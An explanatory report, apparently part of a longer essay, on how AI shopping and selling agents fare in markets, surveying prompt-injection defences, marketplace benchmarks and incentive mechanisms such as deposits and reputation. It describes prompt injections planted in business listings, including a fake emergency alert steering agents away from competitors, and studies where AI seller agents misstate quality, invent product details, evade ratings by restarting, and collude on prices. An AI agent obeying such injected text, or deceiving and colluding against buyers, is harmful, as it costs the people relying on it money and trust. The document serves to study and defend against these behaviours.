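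A system can also lose track of false data. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that labels should follow data when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it or stores it in memory for a later session. They report that their system, NeuroTaint, was much better than FIDES at detecting such flows in 400 test scenarios. But NeuroTaint analyses records of an agent's past actions, so it is better suited to investigating an attack than to stopping one.

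### Who uses these designs?

According to a 2026 SC Media article, no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Its examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. The claim seems fair for what users get by default, but it needs some qualification.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental option to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers have to label each data source, and that the system treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the email tool would therefore leave the agent open to the attack FIDES is meant to prevent. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental support for labels, but only for some tools.

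Google has borrowed part of the idea for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the web page. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The planning model still reads untrusted pages, so it can be deceived, and the checking model can make mistakes. This design probably preserves more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL does, but without CaMeL's guarantees.

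### Users who approve everything

Microsoft's FIDES can ask the user to approve an action that breaks a policy, and Chrome's agent is designed to ask before it makes a payment or sends a message. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. He also mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requests which users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Neither Willison nor the Forum gives figures, so it is unclear how often users approve malicious requests.

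A policy that asks for permission gives no protection if the user approves everything. The fixed plan still helps, because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack would fail before the system asked the user anything. The $1,200 account also limits the loss, however many payments the user approves.

Designers can also have the system ask the user fewer, more informative questions. Microsoft suggests consulting the user only when it matters, for example when an action would reveal information to somebody new, and showing where any untrusted data came from. A request to approve an $80 payment to the electricity company looks routine even if the account number is false. A more useful request would show that the number came from an email and differs from that of the account the user paid last month. The software should take these facts from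 the labels and payment records, not from the model's explanation, which the attacker may have influenced.

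## How do AI agents fare in markets where the other side wants their money?

Spending limits and approved accounts protect a user from thieves, but not from bad deals. Suppose a user would pay up to $100 for a second-hand bike, and the owner would accept as little as $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, but the higher the price, the more of the gain goes to the seller.

An agent that shops for the user can lose money in three ways. The seller can hijack it, for example with a prompt injection in the advert that makes it buy at any price. The seller can mislead it, so that it still works for the user but believes that a cracked frame is sound. Or the seller can outbargain it, so that it knows what it is buying but still pays too much. A model that resists one of these tactics can still lose money to another.

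### When to believe a seller

The bike's owner knows about the crack and knows that $60 would be enough. Economists call this private information, because the buyer doesn't have it. Much of what the two sides tell each other is cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. An example is "I can't go below $90." A refund promise that a court would enforce isn't cheap talk, because it commits the seller.

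Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead to efficient deals. A buyer can test a message by asking whether a seller with different facts would want to send the same one. If a shop charges the same for every frame size, it gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, so a buyer can believe the recommendation. But anyone selling a cracked frame would like buyers to think it is sound, so buyers learn nothing from the claim alone. Game theorists call such empty messages babbling. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes credulity, the error of trusting a message too much despite knowing the sender's incentives.

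Most sellers' interests are only partly opposed to the buyer's. Suppose a roof needs between $0 and $10,000 of work, with every amount equally likely, and only the contractor knows how much. The homeowner wants to pay for exactly the work needed. The contractor wants to do $1,000 more than that, and likes a job less the further it is from this ideal. If the homeowner believed exact figures, the contractor would add $1,000 to each. A homeowner who expected this would subtract $1,000, the contractor would add more, and soon the homeowner could learn nothing from the figures.

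Vaguer messages can still be honest. Suppose the contractor says "small job" when the roof needs less than $3,000 of work and "large job" otherwise. The homeowner approves the average cost for each category, $1,500 or $6,500. If the roof needs exactly $3,000 of work, the contractor would like $4,000, which is equally far from both amounts. The contractor therefore prefers $1,500 when the roof needs less work than that and $6,500 when it needs more, and so has no reason to lie.

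If the contractor wants *b* dollars of extra work, the dividing line is at

5,000 − 2*b*.

At *b* = 2,500 the line reaches zero, and the homeowner no longer learns anything from what the contractor says. At *b* = 500, three categories are possible. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) summarises it as showing that partly aligned interests allow informative messages, but only coarse ones. A shopping agent should therefore treat a seller's precise claims as rough ones unless it can check them.

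Real sellers use cheap talk in this way too. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Sellers seem to use round prices to signal that they are in a hurry. Buyers can believe this because a patient seller would lose money by sending the same signal.

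Trade may stop when the two sides' interests conflict too much for talk to work. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), seller agents using GPT-5.1 regularly set prices at which buyers could expect to lose money, and one-off markets broke down unless sellers were liable for what they sold. Deposits and reputation can also deter lying, but in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), seller agents misstated quality when ratings were the only restraint.

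### A simulated market with 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to see how agents cope with many sellers at once. The market had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in another. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one.

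The researchers measured how well a purchase served the customer by its utility,

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

*V* is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. *P* is the price. If the meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40, so buying the right meal for $18 gives a utility of $22. The same meal without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives −$18. This is rather harsh, since most people would still get some value from eating indoors.

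Some agents did badly even when nobody was trying to trick them. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 65 percent for agents using Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4 percent for those using GPT-4o.

The researchers then had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They tried five tactics:

- false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide
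- invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and fake reviews
- warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants
- a simple prompt injection that told agents to choose this business
- a stronger injection, posing as an emergency alert, that reported closures and criminal investigations at competitors and told agents not to contact them

The first three tactics mislead an agent, and the simple injection hijacks it. The emergency alert combines the two, because an agent that ignored the order might still believe the news about the competitors.

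None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the manipulator when it used prompt injection. False credentials and invented popularity also won extra payments from the two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

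The manipulative texts stayed the same throughout, so even Sonnet 4.5's result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a seller who keeps rewriting a description until sales rise.

### Paying whoever answers first

The models that resisted manipulation were weak in another way, because they usually accepted the first offer they received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post gives the share of purchases that went to each offer, by order of arrival.

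| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that making the first offer made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to win the sale. The advantage was sometimes smaller. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, though the direction of the bias is much clearer.

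A seller doesn't have to lie to exploit an agent that takes the first offer it receives. Suppose a meal is worth $40 to the customer. One restaurant offers it for $30 within a second, and another offers it for $18 a minute later. An agent that takes the first offer gets a utility of $10 instead of $22. The fast restaurant described its food, seating and price accurately, so neither a filter for injected text nor a fact-checker would find anything wrong. Its best response to such an agent is to answer quickly and charge as much as the agent will accept. The slower restaurant can't win the sale by cutting its price, so it will spend its money on speed too.

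An operator could fix this with ordinary software that collects offers for five minutes and then shows them to the model together. The order of the offers would still matter for some models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed them each pair in both orders. Five of the models, all small and mostly old, chose whichever hotel came first 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23 based their choices more on the hotels themselves, but their preferences varied widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A seller who can tell which model is shopping could set prices accordingly.

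Wording can also raise the price an agent will pay. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two matched products and added a sales claim to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices it wins when it costs a fraction *g* more than the other product, the claim's price-equivalent is the smallest *g* for which

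*S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2.

Six kinds of claim differed widely in strength, with price-equivalents ranging from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. On $100 headphones, the strongest was worth about $21 and the weakest less than $2. These differences did not show up when prices were equal, because each kind of claim then won at least 95 percent of choices.

Some of this influence may be reasonable, because a product with 10,000 buyers may well be better. But one of the largest premiums went to a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as returned by 1 in 10 buyers, which is the same fact. Only GPT-4o, by then an old model, went through the full set of tests, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

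### Strong and weak agents at the same office

The sellers in these experiments had nothing real to sell, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in real belongings that the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted adverts, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

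Anthropic ran three other markets in parallel with the same people and goods, but no goods changed hands afterwards. In the real market and one of the others, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know about this difference.

Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets and estimates that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each amount is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. One seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People also completed about two more deals with Opus.

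The agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better deals rather than haggling better. Either way, the people whose agents ran on Haiku did worse, though nobody had hijacked those agents.

Few of the people whose agents got worse deals seem to have noticed. A user who sees only a $38 sale has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. In a survey, employees rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That difference could easily be chance, though with so few people the survey could also have missed a modest preference.

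Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but mostly because their initial asking prices were higher. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Anthropic points out that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more money at stake would have more reason to lie or plant instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Opus would cope with them.

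### What newer models do better

Better models have reduced hijacking the most. Published prompt injections now rarely work on the best models, although attacks trained against a particular model can still succeed. Progress against deception and hard bargaining is less consistent.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured both by having 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. Each started with ¥100,000 and bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some fraudsters inflated their prices, while others sent too few goods or defective ones. A fixed program decided what each supplier would accept, and a language model only put those decisions into words, so an agent couldn't talk a supplier below its minimum price.

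The bargaining score in the table is the amount the agent saved below an item's market price, divided by the gap between the market price and the supplier's minimum. For example, one supplier quoted ¥150 for an item with a market price of ¥200 and a minimum of ¥101. Accepting that quote would score about 0.5, and paying ¥120 would score 0.81.

| Model | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bargaining score with honest suppliers | Assets at the end of the year |
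|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.0% | 0.65 | ¥258,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 0.81 | ¥259,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% | 0.66 | ¥498,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 0.77 | ¥805,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.6% | 0.70 | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.5% | 0.67 | ¥1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.1% | 0.63 | ¥1,100 |

About 26 percent of the suppliers were fraudulent, so a model that bought equally from all of them would have been only slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol still made the most money, partly because most fraudulent suppliers delivered something it could sell. An operator who looked only at profits would have thought its purchasing was excellent.

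Newer releases didn't reliably do better on either measure. Each model had only five runs, and the fraud figures varied so much between runs that small differences between models mean little. Still, the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large. Both contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to how common those suppliers were, but Opus 4.7 ordered from 4 percent of the ones it contacted and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32 percent.

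Just over half of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers went to those selling defective goods. These suppliers quoted ordinary prices and sounded like honest ones, so until the goods arrived the agent had only claims it couldn't verify. Even then, it was hard to tell who had sent the bad items, because the simulation mixed stock from different suppliers. Better reading of messages would help much less against these suppliers than against those who push membership fees or false urgency.

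In bargaining, all 18 models did better than accepting the first quote, but none came close to the suppliers' minimum prices. They captured 19 to 62 percent of the discount still available after the opening quote. Sixteen showed no clear sign of getting lower prices from the same supplier as the year went on.

Agents do worse when the seller opens with an unreasonable price. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the seller, always Gemini 3 Flash, began by asking for more than the buyer was willing to pay. The score was

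(*B* − *P*) / (*B* − *S*),

where *B* is the most the buyer would pay, *S* the least the seller would take and *P* the agreed price. A buyer who pays $98 for the bike scores 0.05. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed almost every deal, but their scores clustered near zero. In 95 percent of its tasks, GPT-4.1 neither followed a sensible procedure nor got a good price. The three newer models mostly did follow one, gathering information and making counteroffers, and still got poor prices about 90 percent of the time. Instructions to get the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

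Microsoft's test had only one seller, and *PriceBench* showed both hotels at once, so an operator can't learn from either whether a newer model would wait for a second offer.

Other experiments complicate Project Deal's suggestion that users should get the strongest model they can. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 struck more even deals than smaller models, but when there was more profit to share, buyers using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini earned more than those using GPT-5.2. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models captured a larger share of the gain as sellers than as buyers, which would put shoppers at a disadvantage if both sides used similar agents.

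Impatience may explain some of the difference between models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions as a buyer and got only 24 percent of the available gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and got 73 percent, but closed the fewest deals of any seller. An agent that never accepts a poor price will sometimes lose a sale that would have benefited both sides.

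Developers can train models to bargain better. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) rewards small models according to the share of the gain they win for their user, and gives no reward for a failed deal. Bargaining skill helps a buyer less once sellers have it too, which is not true of resistance to hijacking. In Project Deal, sellers using Opus got an average of $24.18 from buyers using Haiku but $18.63 from buyers using Opus.

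## Can deposits, penalties and reputation make honesty pay?

A better bargaining agent mostly moves money from one trader to another. Market operators can do more by choosing incentive-compatible rules, under which traders gain nothing by lying.

### An auction that rewards honest bids

Suppose the owner of the second-hand bike auctions it, and each buyer's agent submits one sealed bid. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, an agent whose user values the bike at $100 gains nothing by bidding $100. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid. An agent that guesses wrong can lose the bike to a buyer who values it less.

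In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that honest bidding is the best strategy in this kind of auction. The table shows what the agent gains or loses for its user with three different bids.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids $80 | Agent bids $100 | Agent bids $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | +$30 | +$30 | +$30 |
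| $90 | $0 | +$10 | +$10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The agent's bid determines whether it wins, but the other bids determine the price. An agent that bids less than the item is worth to it can miss a profitable purchase, and one that bids more can win at a loss. The honest bid is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, so the agent doesn't need to predict their bids. This is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium provides, since each strategy in an equilibrium is best only if the other players keep to theirs.

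The auction rewards honesty only about what the bike is worth to each bidder. The seller can still hide a cracked frame, or enter a bid under a false name. If the honest bids are $100 and $70, a false bid of $95 raises the price from $70 to $95. Buyers can cheat too. If three buyers value the bike at $100, $90 and $60, the first can pay the second to stay away, and the price falls from $90 to $60.

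### An $8 deposit

A deposit can discourage a seller from lying about quality. Lei and colleagues tested this in their simulated market, where ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item cost the seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4.

An honest seller therefore made $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who passed off a low-quality item as high-quality made $6, and the buyer lost $4.

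In half of the markets, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the market's software, which knew the truth, then gave the buyer the deposit. The seller ended $2 down: $8 for the sale, minus $2 to make the item and $8 for the deposit. If *q* is the chance of a successful challenge, a lie earns on average

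6(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 6 − 8*q*.

A lie earns $4 on average, the same as an honest sale, when *q* is 1/4. If buyers successfully challenge half of all lies, the average falls to $2. The reasoning is the same as for random inspections, except that the inspectors are buyers, who have a good reason to keep checking. A cheated buyer pays $1 to receive $8, which turns a loss of $4 into a gain of $3.

The threshold of 1/4 applies to a single item. Sellers could spend $18 per round on production, enough for nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones. Nine lies earn 9(6 − 8*q*) dollars and four honest sales earn $16, so a seller maximizing profit over the whole round should keep lying until *q* reaches about 53 percent. This assumes deposits don't come out of the $18, which the paper leaves unclear. It says the budget covers two high-quality items with their deposits, but those would cost $24.

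### Fourteen lies and no lost deposits

The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Reputation alone | Reputation and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216 | 365 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95 | 83 |
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With deposits, lies fell from 13 to 3 percent of sales, and both sides earned more. But the totals show no sign that anyone lost a deposit. The 14 remaining lies earned sellers $84, or $6 each, and the buyers' total includes a loss of $4 on every one. A successful challenge would have changed both figures. Sellers may have lied only about items without a deposit, since deposits were optional, or buyers may not have challenged the lies. Either way, the sellers seem to have responded to the threat of losing money rather than to actual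 losses.

Buyers also had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so bad ratings didn't reduce sales. A seller who wanted only profit would have lied about every item under reputation alone, and could have done the same under the deposit rule by not posting a deposit. The sellers didn't know that ratings wouldn't affect sales, because their instructions said a higher rating might attract more buyers.

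The number of lies varied a good deal between experiments. When sellers received messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt, they told an average of only 7 to 10 lies per run under reputation alone. Deposits reduced the number to zero with the fee message and to one with the debt message, but only from 9.8 to 8 with the price-war message. Deposits plausibly help, but five runs per setting are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

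### What a seller has to lose

Reputation deters lying if buyers avoid known liars and the seller expects to make later sales. At Lei and colleagues' prices, a seller gains $2 from one lie but loses $4 on each later sale it misses, so honesty is the better choice if the seller expects a lie to lose it even one sale.

The threat disappears when the seller is about to leave. Every seller in the simulation said it would switch to low quality when asked to imagine that the current round was the last. Lei and colleagues also cite research on eBay which found that negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left the site.

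A cheap new identity weakens the threat in much the same way. If a seller can reopen under another name for 50 cents and sell as before, cheating that gains it $2 costs it only 50 cents. Reputation then works only if restarting costs at least $2, counting fees and the sales a newcomer misses. When asked to imagine having many bad reviews, sellers chose to restart 63 percent of the time. The question practically invited this answer, but sellers also restarted about eleven times per run during actual trading. A market could charge newcomers a $2 fee, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

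One party can also run many identities at once to gain influence or escape a bad record, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the attack to a 2002 paper by John Douceur and gives a possible example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Someone may have honest reasons for running 90 agents, but counting the agents' votes as 90 independent opinions would badly distort the result.

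### One owner, nine sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a Sybil attack in a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One deceiver controlled up to nine of the sellers and sold only cars in poor condition, but described them as better. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's sellers fell below 0.3, a new seller with a starting reputation of 0.8 replaced it.

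With three false sellers, the deceiver received less than 5 percent of all revenue. With nine, it controlled three-quarters of the sellers but received only 10 to 17 percent of revenue, depending on the buyers' model, so buyers evidently turned down many bad cars. Honest sellers also suffered, because buyers became more cautious in general. Buyers' bids fell from about ten per round with three false sellers to about six with nine.

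Buyers could see each seller's reputation. Honest sellers stayed close to 1, while the deceiver's sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer could have avoided many bad cars by ignoring everyone below 0.7, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers didn't use the gap systematically. When buyers used Gemini 3 Flash and faced six false sellers, instructions to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent, and buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even.

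The deceiver kept each name until its reputation fell below 0.3, although a new name would have started at 0.8. It could have done better by changing names as soon as its reputation fell below 0.8, which would have left buyers a much smaller gap to notice. The market could start newcomers at a lower reputation, but honest newcomers would then find it harder to make a first sale.

### When a good reputation makes theft worthwhile

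A seller with a better reputation has more future business to lose, but customers also trust it with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal what customers have entrusted to it and start again.

To put their baseline figures in dollars, suppose the most reputable agent handles $10,000 of customers' money per period and a newcomer handles $100. An agent earns fees of 6 percent of the money it handles and could steal 70 percent of that money. Starting again costs $500. Assume also that reputations change very slowly and that the agent values each period's income at 90 percent of the previous period's.

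| | Agent handling $1,000 | Agent handling $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $600 | $6,000 |
| Amount it could steal | $700 | $7,000 |
| Cost of starting again | −$500 | −$500 |
| Value of fees after starting again | $54 | $54 |
| **Total value of stealing** | **$254** | **$6,554** |

The more reputable agent steals while the less reputable one stays honest, so a customer who always chose the agent with the best reputation would choose the one with more reason to steal.

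The result depends heavily on how much the agent values the future. If *θ* is the share it could steal, *f* the fee and *β* the weight on the next period's income, the temptation grows with reputation when

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

When *β* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, which is less than 0.7. When *β* is 0.95, it is 1.2, which is more than 0.7, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. Nobody has measured these numbers for real AI agents. An agent that its owner plans to shut down next month may care very little about the future.

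A deposit can make honesty worth more than stealing. If the larger agent has to deposit 10 percent of the money it handles, and tying up that money costs 3 percent of the deposit per period, stealing is worth about $5,550 and honesty $5,700. But the deposit also costs an honest agent $300. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in a version of the model where agents always stay honest, a larger deposit never makes them work harder and may make them work less.

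They also find that letting a caught cheater keep its name with a bad rating generally deters cheating less than making it start again under a new name, because the old name's long record still attracts customers. Making cheaters start again only works if newcomers get little business.

### Ratings that anyone can buy

AI agents can already rate one another in public registries. According to *AgentValve* (2026), registries based on a proposed standard called ERC-8004 have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, and few of their ratings come with evidence that the two sides ever did business. On every blockchain measured, a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a score of 90, which *AgentValve* takes as a typical threshold for trust.

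*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found ratings that seemed to come from Sybil attacks for 205 of 253 validly registered agents that offered a service on Ethereum. Removing these ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that also had other ratings. Someone other than an agent's owner could have posted the suspicious ratings, so they don't prove that the owner committed fraud, but a buyer can't rely on the score either way.

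Payments are harder to fake than opinions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built ratings from 66 million payments involving AI agents. Its method starts with suppliers a buyer already trusts and follows their payments to new suppliers. A thousand fake customers who pay only one another's businesses have no link to the buyer, so they add nothing to the rating. To create a link, an attacker has to spend money where it will register in the buyer's trusted network.

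In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending. Ramji and colleagues estimate that their ratings are therefore about 23 times as hard to manipulate as those from a standard method that compares similar buyers. But the payments averaged about nine cents, so the cost of manipulation might be small compared with a single large theft. A buyer could use such a rating to choose a supplier for a nine-cent purchase and ask for a deposit before a $10,000 one.

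### Penalties when nobody can check the facts

A buyer may never learn whether a shirt is organic, and the marketplace usually knows even less. It sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based on complaints alone.

They gave AI sellers products from real catalogues, withheld some of the details and asked them to write listings. Under pressure to beat their rivals, four models invented 63 to 80 percent of the details they added, despite instructions to be honest. After each round, the marketplace lowered a seller's rating by

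*c*(1 + *λr*) max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *r* is the current rating from 0 to 1, *D* the share of customers who complain and *c* the general severity. The marketplace ignores complaints up to *τ*, which it sets slightly above the rate an honest seller would get by mistake. The term with *λ* makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less closely and so complain less often about each lie.

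Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. Under a flat penalty that counted every complaint, they kept 91 percent.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to liars. The penalty alone hardly changed how much sellers lied. Sellers lied much less when the researchers also added a note to a seller's prompt, after its rating fell, that asked it to reconsider what might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the seller's memory, the share of invented details fell to about 16 and 20 percent for the two models that had lied most. A general note of the same length, added at the same times, had almost no effect.

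Explaining in the prompt how lies affect ratings and sales didn't work nearly as well, and the share of invented details stayed near half. The models gave the right reasons for caution but often still invented details. A marketplace usually can't add the more effective note itself, because it doesn't control the seller's prompt. A seller who wants a lasting business might add the note, but one who plans to restart under a new name has no reason to.

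A dishonest seller can also keep its complaint rate just below the level that triggers a penalty. Suppose 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, half of misled buyers complain, and penalties begin when 7.5 percent of all buyers complain. The seller can then mislead about 6 percent of its buyers without a penalty. If only one in ten misled buyers complains, it can mislead half of its buyers. If misled buyers complain no more often than satisfied ones, it can mislead all of its buyers. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests. The marketplace doesn't need to know the truth, but enough buyers have to discover it, so the penalty is least useful for claims they can't easily check, such as "organic".

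### Rules that exist only in a prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five mechanisms across 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple two-player games. In one scenario, two countries decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each does better by building them, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built them.

The study tested five mechanisms by adding a description of each to the scenarios: messages between the players, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a mediator who recommends an action to each player. Without a mechanism, six models reached the best joint outcome 62 percent of the time. All five mechanisms raised that rate on average, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for binding contracts to 31 for the mediator.

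Contracts and messages both backfired in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight if the other swerves, but both crash if neither does. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages. A real contract that forced both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash.

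In these tests nobody blocked an action, collected a penalty or made a payment. The text could have changed the models' answers for reasons unrelated to incentives. For example, a mediator's recommendation comes close to telling the model what to choose. Wording also had a large effect on the models' choices when there was no mechanism. Given only the payoffs of games like the weapons scenario, models made the selfish choice about 91 percent of the time. When the same games were presented as stories, both players cooperated in 47 percent of cases.

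The studies by Lei and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues provide better evidence because their software calculated the consequences and carried them into later rounds. But the sellers had no real money at stake, and no human owner was looking for ways around the rules. A market operator would learn more by letting outsiders try to profit from the mechanism before opening it to the public.

### Who checks, and who collects?

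A deposit works even if the seller is anonymous, because the market already holds the money. But somebody has to judge each challenge, and that judge will sometimes be wrong. If an honest seller loses its deposit with probability *e*, its average profit falls to 4 − 8*e*. Honesty then pays better than lying when

*q* − *e* > 1/4.

If the judge catches 40 percent of liars but also punishes 20 percent of honest sellers, lying raises a seller's chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, and lying is more profitable than honesty. A larger deposit would restore the incentive to be honest, but honest sellers would lose more each time the judge punished them by mistake. Buyers may also make false challenges, since a successful one earns them $7.

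Someone also has to enforce the judgement. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard under which a client sets the payment aside and an evaluator decides whether the supplier receives it. A supplier who stands to lose $8 would pay up to $8 to bribe the evaluator. The evaluator therefore needs something to lose too, such as its own deposit, and someone then has to judge the evaluator.

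AI agents may not respond to payoffs as the theory assumes. Lei and colleagues' sellers lied less than would have been profitable, while Yang and colleagues' sellers kept lying even when it lost them sales. An agent can also misunderstand the rules. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses an incident in which agents acted on a mistaken belief about what would be checked.

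The agent's principal may respond to lost deposits more reliably than the agent does, because the money belongs to the principal. After losing a few deposits, the principal can change the agent's instructions or replace its model. Simulations in which the same agents play for ten rounds leave this out, so they may underestimate how well deposits work over a longer period.

### Sellers who act together

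Most of these rules assume each seller acts alone. A group of sellers can tell the truth about every product and still harm buyers by keeping prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that stable collusion requires members to monitor one another and credibly threaten to punish anyone who cheats.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models acted as sellers and set prices over repeated rounds. Three sellers that took future profits into account kept prices 36 percent above the competitive level, defined as the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The gap fell to 11 percent with four sellers and 3 percent with five. Collusion broke down when a language model faced a simpler learning program that couldn't interpret its pricing signals.

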